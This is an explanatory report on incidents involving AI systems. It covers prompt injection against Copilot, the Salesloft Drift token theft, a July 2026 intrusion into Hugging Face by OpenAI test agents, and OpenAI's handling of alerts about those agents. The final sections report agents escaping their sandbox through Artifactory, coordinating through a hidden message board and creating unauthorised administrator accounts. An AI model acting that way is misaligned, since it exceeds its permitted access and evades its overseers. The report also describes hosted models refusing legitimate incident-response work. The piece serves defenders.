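SearchLeak scored 6.5, one point below NIST's score for EchoLeak, because the victim had to click. Its other ratings were the same. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak 9.3, which was 1.8 points above NIST's score, because it judged the impact to be more severe. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical, although its scale normally rates an injection that needs a click as important. It treats the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Customers have no patch to schedule, so they can use these ratings mainly to decide how urgently to search their logs.

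### What a customer's security team could do

Copilot can read whatever its user can read. If a company lets all staff open its salary files, an attacker who uses prompt injection against any employee's Copilot may be able to reach them. The most useful precaution is therefore to remove access that people do not need. Administrators can also put sensitivity labels on confidential files and block Copilot from using them, but this doesn't protect unlabelled files.

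A team can also restrict outside content. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) lists existing controls that stop Copilot from searching the web or accepting prompts containing sensitive details such as social security numbers. A newer control keeps external email out of Copilot's answers. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), its preview began in June 2026, but its general release has slipped to June 2027, two years after the EchoLeak disclosure. The control is off unless an administrator enables it.

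Blocking Copilot's access to outside email would have closed the route EchoLeak used, but an attacker's text can also arrive in a shared document or web page. The block would also prevent a salesperson from using Copilot to summarise a customer's email, so a company might reasonably apply it first to staff who handle the most sensitive files.

The logs matter because Copilot concealed where the instructions had come from, so users were unlikely to notice an attack. Microsoft's audit records show who used Copilot and when, which files and emails it opened, and whether a detector found an injection in any of them. An attack that the detector missed would not be flagged, so analysts could also search for interactions in which Copilot read both an outside email and a confidential file. Many of these would be innocent, and the audit log does not contain the full prompts and answers needed to identify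 the attacks. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that investigators have to retrieve that text with a separate tool.

In Microsoft's playbook, investigators first establish who used the system and when. They then check what the system opened and whether that was normal, and consider warnings such as injection alerts in that context. This order helps when the detector has missed something, because the search does not depend on an alert.

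Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default, so on the day of disclosure a customer could have searched back to about 13 December 2024, shortly before Aim reported the flaw. A customer who waited would have lost a day of records for each day of delay. The records can also be incomplete, and Microsoft had to fix a gap in them in August 2025 (Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025)).

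### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Its argument, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, starts with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters a command where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

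A language model has no such separation between its instructions and an email it is summarising, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to ignore commands in it, or filter out suspicious phrases. David C thinks the first two make attacks harder, but he is wary of filters because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges. He advises that a language model may not suit the task if a company cannot accept the remaining risk.

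*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports this with a proof about current designs, in which trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations. The model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, untrusted text enters the calculations that determine what the model does, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the infinite number of ways to express the same command. Perfect prevention is therefore impossible in these models unless something keeps instructions and data separate. The proof does not rule out prevention in a new design with separate channels for the two. It also does not establish how often attacks will succeed, which matters more to a company deciding whether to use an assistant.

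The main reply is that a model can be fooled without causing harm. Microsoft compares this approach to long-standing protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors in ordinary programs. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which always block a particular action whatever the model produces. For example, software outside the model can refuse to send data to an unknown address, or require a person to approve each email before it goes out. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells designers to assume that some injections will succeed.

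The NCSC recommends the same approach, so the disagreement is mostly about whether limiting the damage counts as a fix. David C relays a rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to the user's private files while reading a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's emailed quotation with last year's contract.

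*INFUSE* (2026), published in October, tested two controls outside the model, using agents that run commands. One followed the principle of CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, which sets the permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. The other was Progent. Neither control clearly reduced successful attacks, though a defence inside the model did help. In nine of ten comparisons, the margins of error for agents with and without a control overlapped, so a small benefit remains possible. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The researchers had adapted both controls to their own setting and had not built the full CaMeL system, so the result does not show that the original design fails.

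*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reported better results in November. Its program, Argus, monitors an agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, and compares them with what the user wanted. In tests with 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, it blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, and the agents remained useful for ordinary tasks. Even so, if Argus had the same independent chance of blocking each attempt, it would stop five in a row only 22% of the time. Some of the attacks it missed might fail for other reasons, but a company using such a monitor would still need to limit which files the agent can open.

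## The Salesloft Drift breach: revoking a chatbot's access to company data

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without any known theft, but in August 2025 intruders stole data through Drift, a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift needed access to its customers' other software, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support requests. The intruders took the access tokens that Drift's owner, Salesloft, held for this purpose and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

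An access token is a string of characters that a service gives a program to let it into an account without a password. Drift's tokens followed OAuth, a common standard in which an access token usually expires soon and the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. Anyone who copies these tokens can normally do whatever the program can, and changing passwords does not necessarily stop them.

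The intruders did not attack the model behind the chatbot or even need to interact with it, and they could have carried out the same theft through any connected program. The case is still relevant to AI maintenance because a chatbot that uses company data needs its own account, and somebody has to know what that account can access and how to cancel it. Agents generally need more access than a sales chatbot does. The theft also seems to fit NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, since the tokens were information stored on an AI system.

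### From the theft to the shutdown

Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, investigated for Salesloft and found that an intruder had used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's servers at Amazon and took the customers' tokens. According to the notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the whole intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September.

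Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google's threat intelligence group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder began copying Salesforce data by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. They concluded that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems, and searched the copied text for them. Salesforce had no flaw to repair, because the intruder was using valid tokens.

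Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The statements are compatible because Google was counting possible victims and 700 is a small fraction of Salesforce's customers. Neither company published a count of confirmed thefts.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's notice that day mentioned a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers who read it had little reason to search their logs.

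Salesloft also said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The intruder had also stolen tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security.

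Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves had to revoke those keys one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Customers who had followed the original advice to reconnect may therefore have given a new token to a system that was not yet safe.

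### Cloudflare's response

Cloudflare, which runs security and network services for websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it and Salesforce to handle support requests (Cloudflare, 2025). The table shows the events its investigators reconstructed from the logs and the company's response, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | Someone tests a Cloudflare customer's token, which turns out to be invalid |
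| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential |
| 13–14 August | The intruder studies the support cases and checks how much data the account may request |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The intruder copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the copying job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the tokens, but Cloudflare does not know that it is affected |
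| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare goes beyond the suppliers' recommended steps, disables Drift's account and removes all Salesloft software |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces exposed tokens and starts reconnecting other services |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies all affected customers by email and in their online dashboards |

Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the main copying, too late to protect Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare could have been warned earlier, because the intruder had been logging in from an unfamiliar address for more than four days before the copying. Cloudflare now recommends alarms for such logins and for large exports. It adds that security teams need records of when one supplier's program uses another's, but that these are hard to collect.

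Cloudflare put staff from security, IT, product, legal, communications and senior management under one incident command. It divided the work into four parts: removing the intruder, replacing the credentials of every program connected to Salesforce, replacing credentials for other outside services, and finding out which customers were at risk.

The last part took the most investigation. The intruder had copied contact details, subject lines and correspondence, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers for passwords or keys, but some had pasted them, or logs containing them, into support requests. Staff wrote programs to search the stolen text for strings in the format of a Cloudflare token and for strings too random to be ordinary words. They found 104 Cloudflare tokens and replaced them all between nine and twelve days after the main copying. They saw no sign that anyone had misused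 the tokens.

Cloudflare could replace only the secrets it had issued. If a customer had pasted the password to its own server into a support case, only the customer could change it. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat everything in their support cases as compromised and explained how to download old cases to check.

The company reconnected its other services one by one, with new secrets that it now replaces every week. Weekly replacement offers limited protection. The intruder first logged in about four and a half days before the main copying. If Drift's token had been replaced weekly, on a randomly chosen day of the week, there would have been about a 65% chance of replacing it in that gap (4.5 / 7). But an intruder who expects this can copy everything on the first day, and one who is still inside the supplier's systems can take the new token.

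### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

The intruder also had a token for a Salesforce account at Okta, which sells login and identity software, but could not get in with it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Drift's servers used a known range of addresses, and the intruder was connecting from outside it.

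Okta has a commercial interest in this kind of advice, but it is sound, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) also recommends address restrictions. These restrictions would not stop an intruder who sent requests from the supplier's own servers, which was a real possibility here because the intruder had reached Drift's servers at Amazon. Okta also recommends tying a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so that an intruder who copies the token cannot use it without also stealing the key.

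Other companies were safer because they had given Drift less access. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had removed Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

### Amazon's three lessons

Robert Saul manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, Saul argued that the teams that respond fastest to AI incidents have better preparation in three areas, not more tools or people. Saul describes this as a pattern from the team's work but gives no case numbers, so it is informed opinion. The Drift breach and those that followed it support much of the argument.

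One area is the inventory of non-human identities, in which Saul includes service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens, trust between agents, and the credentials of the software that builds and coordinates AI systems. Response teams often have no record of these. For each identity, Saul wants a record of its permissions, its normal behaviour, the business function that depends on it, and a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. Each identity also needs a tested playbook that states who revokes it, how they do so, and how they confirm that the identity no longer works.

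Klue, which supplies companies with information about their competitors, was breached in June 2026 through a credential that had no owner. Klue had created the credential to test a connection to another service, then abandoned the project and left the credential active, even though nobody needed it any more. An intruder used it to obtain customers' tokens and copy their Salesforce data, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026).

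Saul's next lesson is to arrange telemetry in advance. Besides the fields that CoSAI lists, Saul recommends a reference card that links each business function to the questions investigators will ask, the log that contains the answers and the search to run. Saul also advises keeping logs for at least as long as the organisation usually takes to detect an incident. That minimum is low, because an incident that takes longer than usual to detect would have begun before the oldest log. Salesloft announced the Drift problem 151 days after the intrusion began, by which time a company that kept 90 days of logs would have lost those from the first two months.

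The remaining lesson is to agree on containment decisions before an incident. Saul warns that an improvised measure can do more damage than the attacker, for instance if stopping an agent halfway through a task leaves records inconsistent. For each part of an AI system, teams should therefore write a decision tree that lists the available measures, including doing nothing, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Security staff, machine learning engineers and business managers should then rehearse it together.

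Salesforce's reaction to the Drift breach shows how much disruption revoking access can cause. After blocking Drift on 28 August, it also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution. Sales staff could still make calls and send emails, but Salesforce no longer received a record of them, and some managers lost access to their forecasts. Salesloft's AI agents kept using customer data that was no longer being updated. Before reconnecting, Salesloft had to help customers reconcile two sets of records. Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main product, so the wider block may have prevented little, but Salesforce could not have known this in August.

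Another speaker at the workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity, argued that containment for agents has to limit what they are authorised to do, whereas older methods isolate part of a network (NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*). The Drift breach fits this argument well, because isolating Cloudflare's own network would not have stopped the intruder, who used Drift's tokens to access Salesforce directly.

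### A containment decision for a customer-service agent

This is an illustrative example with invented figures. An online shop's agent handles 60 conversations an hour. In 40 of them it only looks up orders, and in the other 20 it also issues a refund or changes an address. At 10:00 the agent's supplier warns that an intruder may have copied the token the agent uses to reach the shop's customer records.

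| Measure | What it stops | What continues | What it breaks | Who may accept the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the token | All use of the token, by the agent or an intruder | Misuse of data already copied | All 60 conversations an hour, plus any unfinished refunds | The incident commander for four hours, then the head of customer service |
| Make the agent's account read-only | Refunds and address changes | Copying of customer records | 20 conversations an hour | The head of customer service for the delays, but only the executive responsible for customer data for the continued exposure |
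| Switch to human staff | Wrong answers and actions by the agent | Use of the stolen token without the agent | Short waiting times | The head of customer service |

Switching to human staff does not stop the theft, because the token works whether or not the chatbot is running. Making the account read-only prevents fraudulent refunds but still lets the intruder copy records, which was the purpose of the Drift attack. Engineers also have to reduce the permissions of the account itself, because if they only issue a new token with fewer permissions, the old one keeps its original permissions until somebody revokes it.

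The commander should therefore revoke the token and pass the conversations to staff at the same time. Suppose four people are free and each can handle six conversations an hour. They deal with 24 of the 60, so 36 customers an hour have to wait. If the team needs three hours to check the warning and issue a new token, 108 customers wait. At $15 each in lost sales and goodwill, that costs $1,620. The four people's time, at $30 an hour each, adds $360, for a total of $1,980.

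If a theft of the customer records would cost the shop $400,000, revoking the token is worthwhile when

p × $400,000 > $1,980

where p is the chance that revocation prevents a theft. The break-even value is about 0.5%. A specific warning from the supplier should put p well above that, unless the intruder has probably finished copying already. The calculation is rough, but it explains why the commander should not need anyone's permission at 10:00. At Cloudflare the main copying took just over three minutes, which is less time than it can take to get an executive on the phone.

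Other problems with the same agent call for other measures, so the shop's decision tree might run as follows:

1. If an outsider may have the token, revoke it and send all conversations to staff.
2. If the token is safe but the agent is revealing private data, suspend the agent and send all conversations to staff.
3. If the agent is only making changes it should not make, make its account read-only and let staff handle refunds and addresses.
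4. If the agent is only giving wrong answers on one topic, send that topic to staff.

After revoking the token, an engineer tries it again to confirm that Salesforce, or whichever service holds the records, rejects it. The engineer also checks that the refresh token no longer works and that the agent tells customers it cannot see their orders instead of guessing. Staff compare the refund list with the payment records to find any refunds that stopped halfway. The shop should not issue a new token until the supplier has explained how the old one leaked and what it has done in response.

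### Supplier access and contracts

Similar thefts followed the Drift breach. In autumn 2025, intruders stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of software that connects to Salesforce, and Salesforce again revoked them all (Help Net Security's *Salesforce investigates new incident echoing Salesloft Drift compromise*). In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed that intruders had entered its internal systems with tokens taken from Context.ai, a supplier of AI tools (Trend Micro). The thefts continued in November, when Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers were also collecting tokens for AI services.

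It is less clear who was responsible, though a team can revoke a stolen token without knowing who took it. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts to a single criminal group. But in 2025 Google found no compelling evidence linking the Drift intruder to any known group, and one of Klue's customers suspected a new group.

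Customers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign the contract. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the company has required its critical suppliers since late 2023 to support central login, automatic removal of old accounts, IP address restrictions for both people and programs, and detailed logs. Okta admits that many suppliers do not offer address restrictions. A smaller customer can't force them to add these, but it can refuse to connect their products to its most sensitive records.

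The contract should also cover notification. Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare three days after they had revoked the tokens. Customers could ask the supplier to warn them directly within 24 hours of any emergency revocation, and to say whether it suspects theft and which logs they should search. The contract can also specify who revokes each kind of credential, so that customers don't assume the supplier is handling keys that only customers can cancel.

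Ending a contract also creates work. Salesloft, now combined with the software company Clari, announced in March 2026 that it would gradually retire Drift, without setting a single end date, according to the competing supplier ChatBot. It is referring customers to 1mind, which on 30 May joined the list of firms that handle Salesloft and Clari customers' data. Customers who switch will need to add the new supplier's tokens to their inventory, revoke Drift's, and confirm that the old ones no longer work.

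## Hugging Face in July 2026: investigating an attack carried out by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The response team recovered about 17,600 separate actions from 9 to 13 July, far more evidence than in the Drift case, where Cloudflare's investigators could trace the intruder through a few logins and one large export. The team had to work without knowing whose agents they were, because OpenAI did not publicly identify itself until 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

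### The alarm and the weekend

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an AI-assisted system detected the intrusion from the link between several signals. The system uses a language model to sort the company's security telemetry, separating signs of a real problem from harmless daily alerts.

An invented example shows why such links matter. Suppose that five kinds of minor alert each occur on one normal day in ten. None justifies waking anyone on its own, but if they were independent, all five would occur on the same day only once in 100,000 days. Real alerts are not independent, since one faulty software update can trigger several. A person or a model therefore has to read the alerts and consider whether they have an innocent explanation.

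The alarm came too late to stop the intrusion from spreading. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but their priority stayed too low and nobody connected them in time. The early probing also resembled the company's own automated processes. SANS, an American institute that trains security staff, reports from the company's debrief that the alerts came in at the wrong severity over a weekend and that the system never paged anyone on call.

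About two thirds of the recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, including 7,677 on Saturday, or one every 11 seconds. At 19:53 UTC that day, the agents started a program with full control of the machine it ran on. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential for an account that a setup error had given administrator rights over several groups of machines. A responder who noticed the program and acted within two hours might have prevented the use of the credential. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) quotes Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, who advises teams to check now whether they can detect this kind of program when it starts unexpectedly.

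Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A standard working week covers 40 of 168 hours, so about three in four alerts arriving at random times would fall outside office hours. Faster paging helps only if the system rates an alert as severe, which it did not do in July. SANS therefore recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event is critical. These rules will also produce false alarms that wake people, and a team has to decide how many it can tolerate.

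Decoys can avoid some of this difficulty. A security team might leave a fake password where an intruder would find it, and since no legitimate program uses the password, any attempt to use it is reason to page someone. Hugging Face's staff said at the debrief that they should have had decoys in place. An agent that tries everything it finds is especially likely to trigger one. But SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion, points out that nobody had told these agents to be stealthy. A criminal's agents might be much stealthier.

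### Containment and recovery

The agents got in through flaws in the software that processes datasets uploaded to the platform, which let a malicious dataset run code on Hugging Face's machines. The team closed these paths and cut off the intruder's network access, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. Closing the paths alone would not have been enough, because the agents had already spread to other machines and collected credentials.

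The team rebuilt the affected machines from clean images, which are trusted copies of a machine's software. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the machines, and it looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. The team rebuilt any machine it was unsure about. Some of this work was probably unnecessary, but examining every suspicious file would have taken longer, and one mistake could have left the intruder inside. Rebuilding also wipes evidence, which makes CoSAI's advice to make forensic copies first particularly important.

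Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. The later analysis supports that precaution. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding it.

The agents had also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which let them forge tokens that the systems accepted. In such a case, responders have to replace the signing key as well as cancel existing tokens. OpenAI's staff later contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

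The company then had to find out whether the agents had altered anything its users download. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it said it had verified as clean. The team had compared each package's hash with the expected one, which is reliable as long as the agents could not also alter the list of expected hashes.

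This check was necessary because the agents had gained permission to change the company's source code. A review found no unauthorised changes. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no tampered package does not mean the intruder lacked the access to make one. Similarly, network records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database but could not prove that no data had left.

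On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. By 27 July the company reported, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. The agents had also read some operational records of search queries.

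### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, the team retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The team matched these logs to records from Hugging Face's systems and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. It then used language-model agents to build the timeline, list the credentials involved, extract signs that could help identify the intruder elsewhere, and separate real effects from decoy activity.

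Hugging Face says this took hours when such work would usually take days. The SANS panel said it took about a day, compared with the usual three or four. Either account is plausible given the volume. At one minute per action, one analyst would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. At one minute per cluster, four analysts working eight hours a day would need just over three days, and many clusters would take longer than a minute.

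The speed is useful only if the timeline is accurate. The model that writes the timeline can misread an entry or invent a connection, and the attackers' logs were also unreliable. They contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, repeated steps that had already succeeded, and pointless commands mixed with skilled ones. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association that published a postmortem with help from the response team, warns investigators to expect invented evidence on a large scale.

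Even a genuine command may have had no effect. Hugging Face told Fortune that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI tool that listed every deletion command as a deletion would therefore have reported damage that never happened.

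An analyst can tell real damage from apparent damage by comparing each claim with a record that the intruder did not write. The table applies this method to the main findings.

| Apparent event | Independent evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents opened datasets with test solutions | The platform's access records | They accessed five datasets |
| They copied an internal database | Network records | They read from it, but did not copy it in bulk |
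| They changed source code or packages | Change history and package hashes | They had permission to make changes, but the review found none |
| They installed rootkits | Comparison with known test code | The team could not always tell, so it rebuilt the machines |

People can't check thousands of entries this carefully, but they can check every entry that affects a major decision, such as which credentials to replace or which customers to notify. They can test the rest by comparing a random sample with the original logs. As in the returns-policy example, 300 checks without an error would suggest an error rate below 1%. Checking entries does not reveal events missing from the timeline, so they should also sample events from the original logs and check that the timeline accounts for each one.

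To do this, analysts need to know how to investigate without AI. At the SANS panel, Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's postmortem, compared the older methods to a bicycle and AI-assisted work to an electric bicycle. Forensic instructors have taught the underlying techniques for twenty years.

### When the models refused

Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models hosted by their suppliers. Safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands and malicious code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

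The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says the switch delayed the response.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argues that each refusal forces an analyst back to manual work while the attacker faces no such limit. Refusals may also do little to stop criminals who can use other models. SecureWorld reports that ThreatDown, which sells security products, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as having no guardrails. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The count does not measure how capable the models are or what people do with them.

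However, suppliers have good reason to be careful. CTech explains that defensive work can look almost identical to an attack when seen out of context, and that a model able to explain malicious code to a researcher could also help a criminal improve it. An attacker can claim to be investigating an incident. The risk is real, since Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes hacking operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

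In June, a month before the break-in, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported experts' warnings that suppliers might also remove abilities that defenders rely on if they expected their governments to punish them for models that can find security flaws. Hugging Face, however, said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Trusted-access schemes try to satisfy both sides by verifying users in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one in February, and Anthropic had a similar scheme by April. That month, Helton (2026) described running into the new filters during security work in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. But after the break-in, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading supplier offered incident responders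 a verified way around the refusals.

That claim was too strong, but the existing schemes did not suit an emergency. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the company's scheme, which was free but required an application. The scheme covered only Opus and Sonnet, so approval would not have helped with Fable. Users also had to let Anthropic retain their data, which is a serious drawback when the evidence contains working passwords.

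### What suppliers have changed

In July, after the incident, OpenAI announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme (OpenAI, 2026). On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing security flaws. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had given the model stricter protections against misuse and trained it to be more cautious about users' intentions. The model could help verified defenders, but that caution could also bring back the problem that Hugging Face faced.

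Anthropic addressed incident response more directly in October, when it replaced its single level of access with three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, while the other two levels are for authorised attack testing and specialised work. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* says that independent researchers can apply for Defense Access and that all three levels now include its Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet. Approved users face fewer automatic blocks, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full.

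A response team should therefore apply before it has an incident, then test whether the model will process malicious code. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends running this test within a month and including a model's refusal in a tabletop exercise. It also advises keeping an open-weight model ready, much as companies keep an outside response firm on retainer. In SANS's account of the postmortem, Lee writes that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

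The fallback does not have to be expensive. SANS advises small teams to rent computing capacity instead of buying it, use software that lets them change models easily, and get the arrangement approved beforehand. Renting sends the evidence outside the company, so the contract needs to specify who can read it and when the provider must delete it. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* recommends keeping both options, with commercial models for tasks where they are better and local ones for private data or very large logs. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on local models, but the advice fits what happened at Hugging Face.

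The fallback model also needs checking, and Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not tested GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour before relying on it. A team can test a model on a past incident whose facts the team already knows, and run it on machines with no internet connection so that it cannot send evidence elsewhere. Even with both precautions, the model could leave certain events out of its timeline, so analysts still have to compare the timeline with the raw logs.

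## OpenAI in summer 2026: how alerts about its own agents were handled

While Hugging Face's staff were trying to find out whose agents had broken in, OpenAI already had much of the answer in its records. Its responders had investigated agents from the same hacking test on 27 June and again on 5 July. The test continued after the first investigation and resumed two days after the second began. OpenAI described these events in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The report is the company's own account and identifies staff only by role, but it includes several decisions that reflect badly on the company.

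The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses it to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and switches off the filters that normally block hacking because they would hide what the model can do. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could fetch files that the agents could not, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

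### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory became an unofficial message board. The agents shared one set of login details, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, some had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

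Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team, say whether the team told the security staff, or mention any decision that followed. The team may have regarded the behaviour as a research problem, because models often find unintended shortcuts during training. OpenAI did not start a new internal process for reporting safety issues until September, when it also disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

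On 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan that shows which machines on a network accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call response staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not say whether these staff could have ordered a stop or only recommended one.

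The advice is understandable, since scanning is normal in a hacking test. But Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not a target in the test. The responders correctly identified the source of the scan, but that did not establish whether the agents were allowed to run it.

They also missed how much access the agents had already gained. On the evening of 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights in Artifactory and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. Responders did not report finding an unauthorised account until 5 July. Checking the list of administrators against the kind of inventory of approved accounts that Saul recommends could have exposed both accounts more than a week earlier.

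### The repair on 5 July

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, staff who were restoring it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. Responders found the unauthorised account, along with altered settings and added programs that could run commands. Together, these meant the agents had taken control of Artifactory.

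The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

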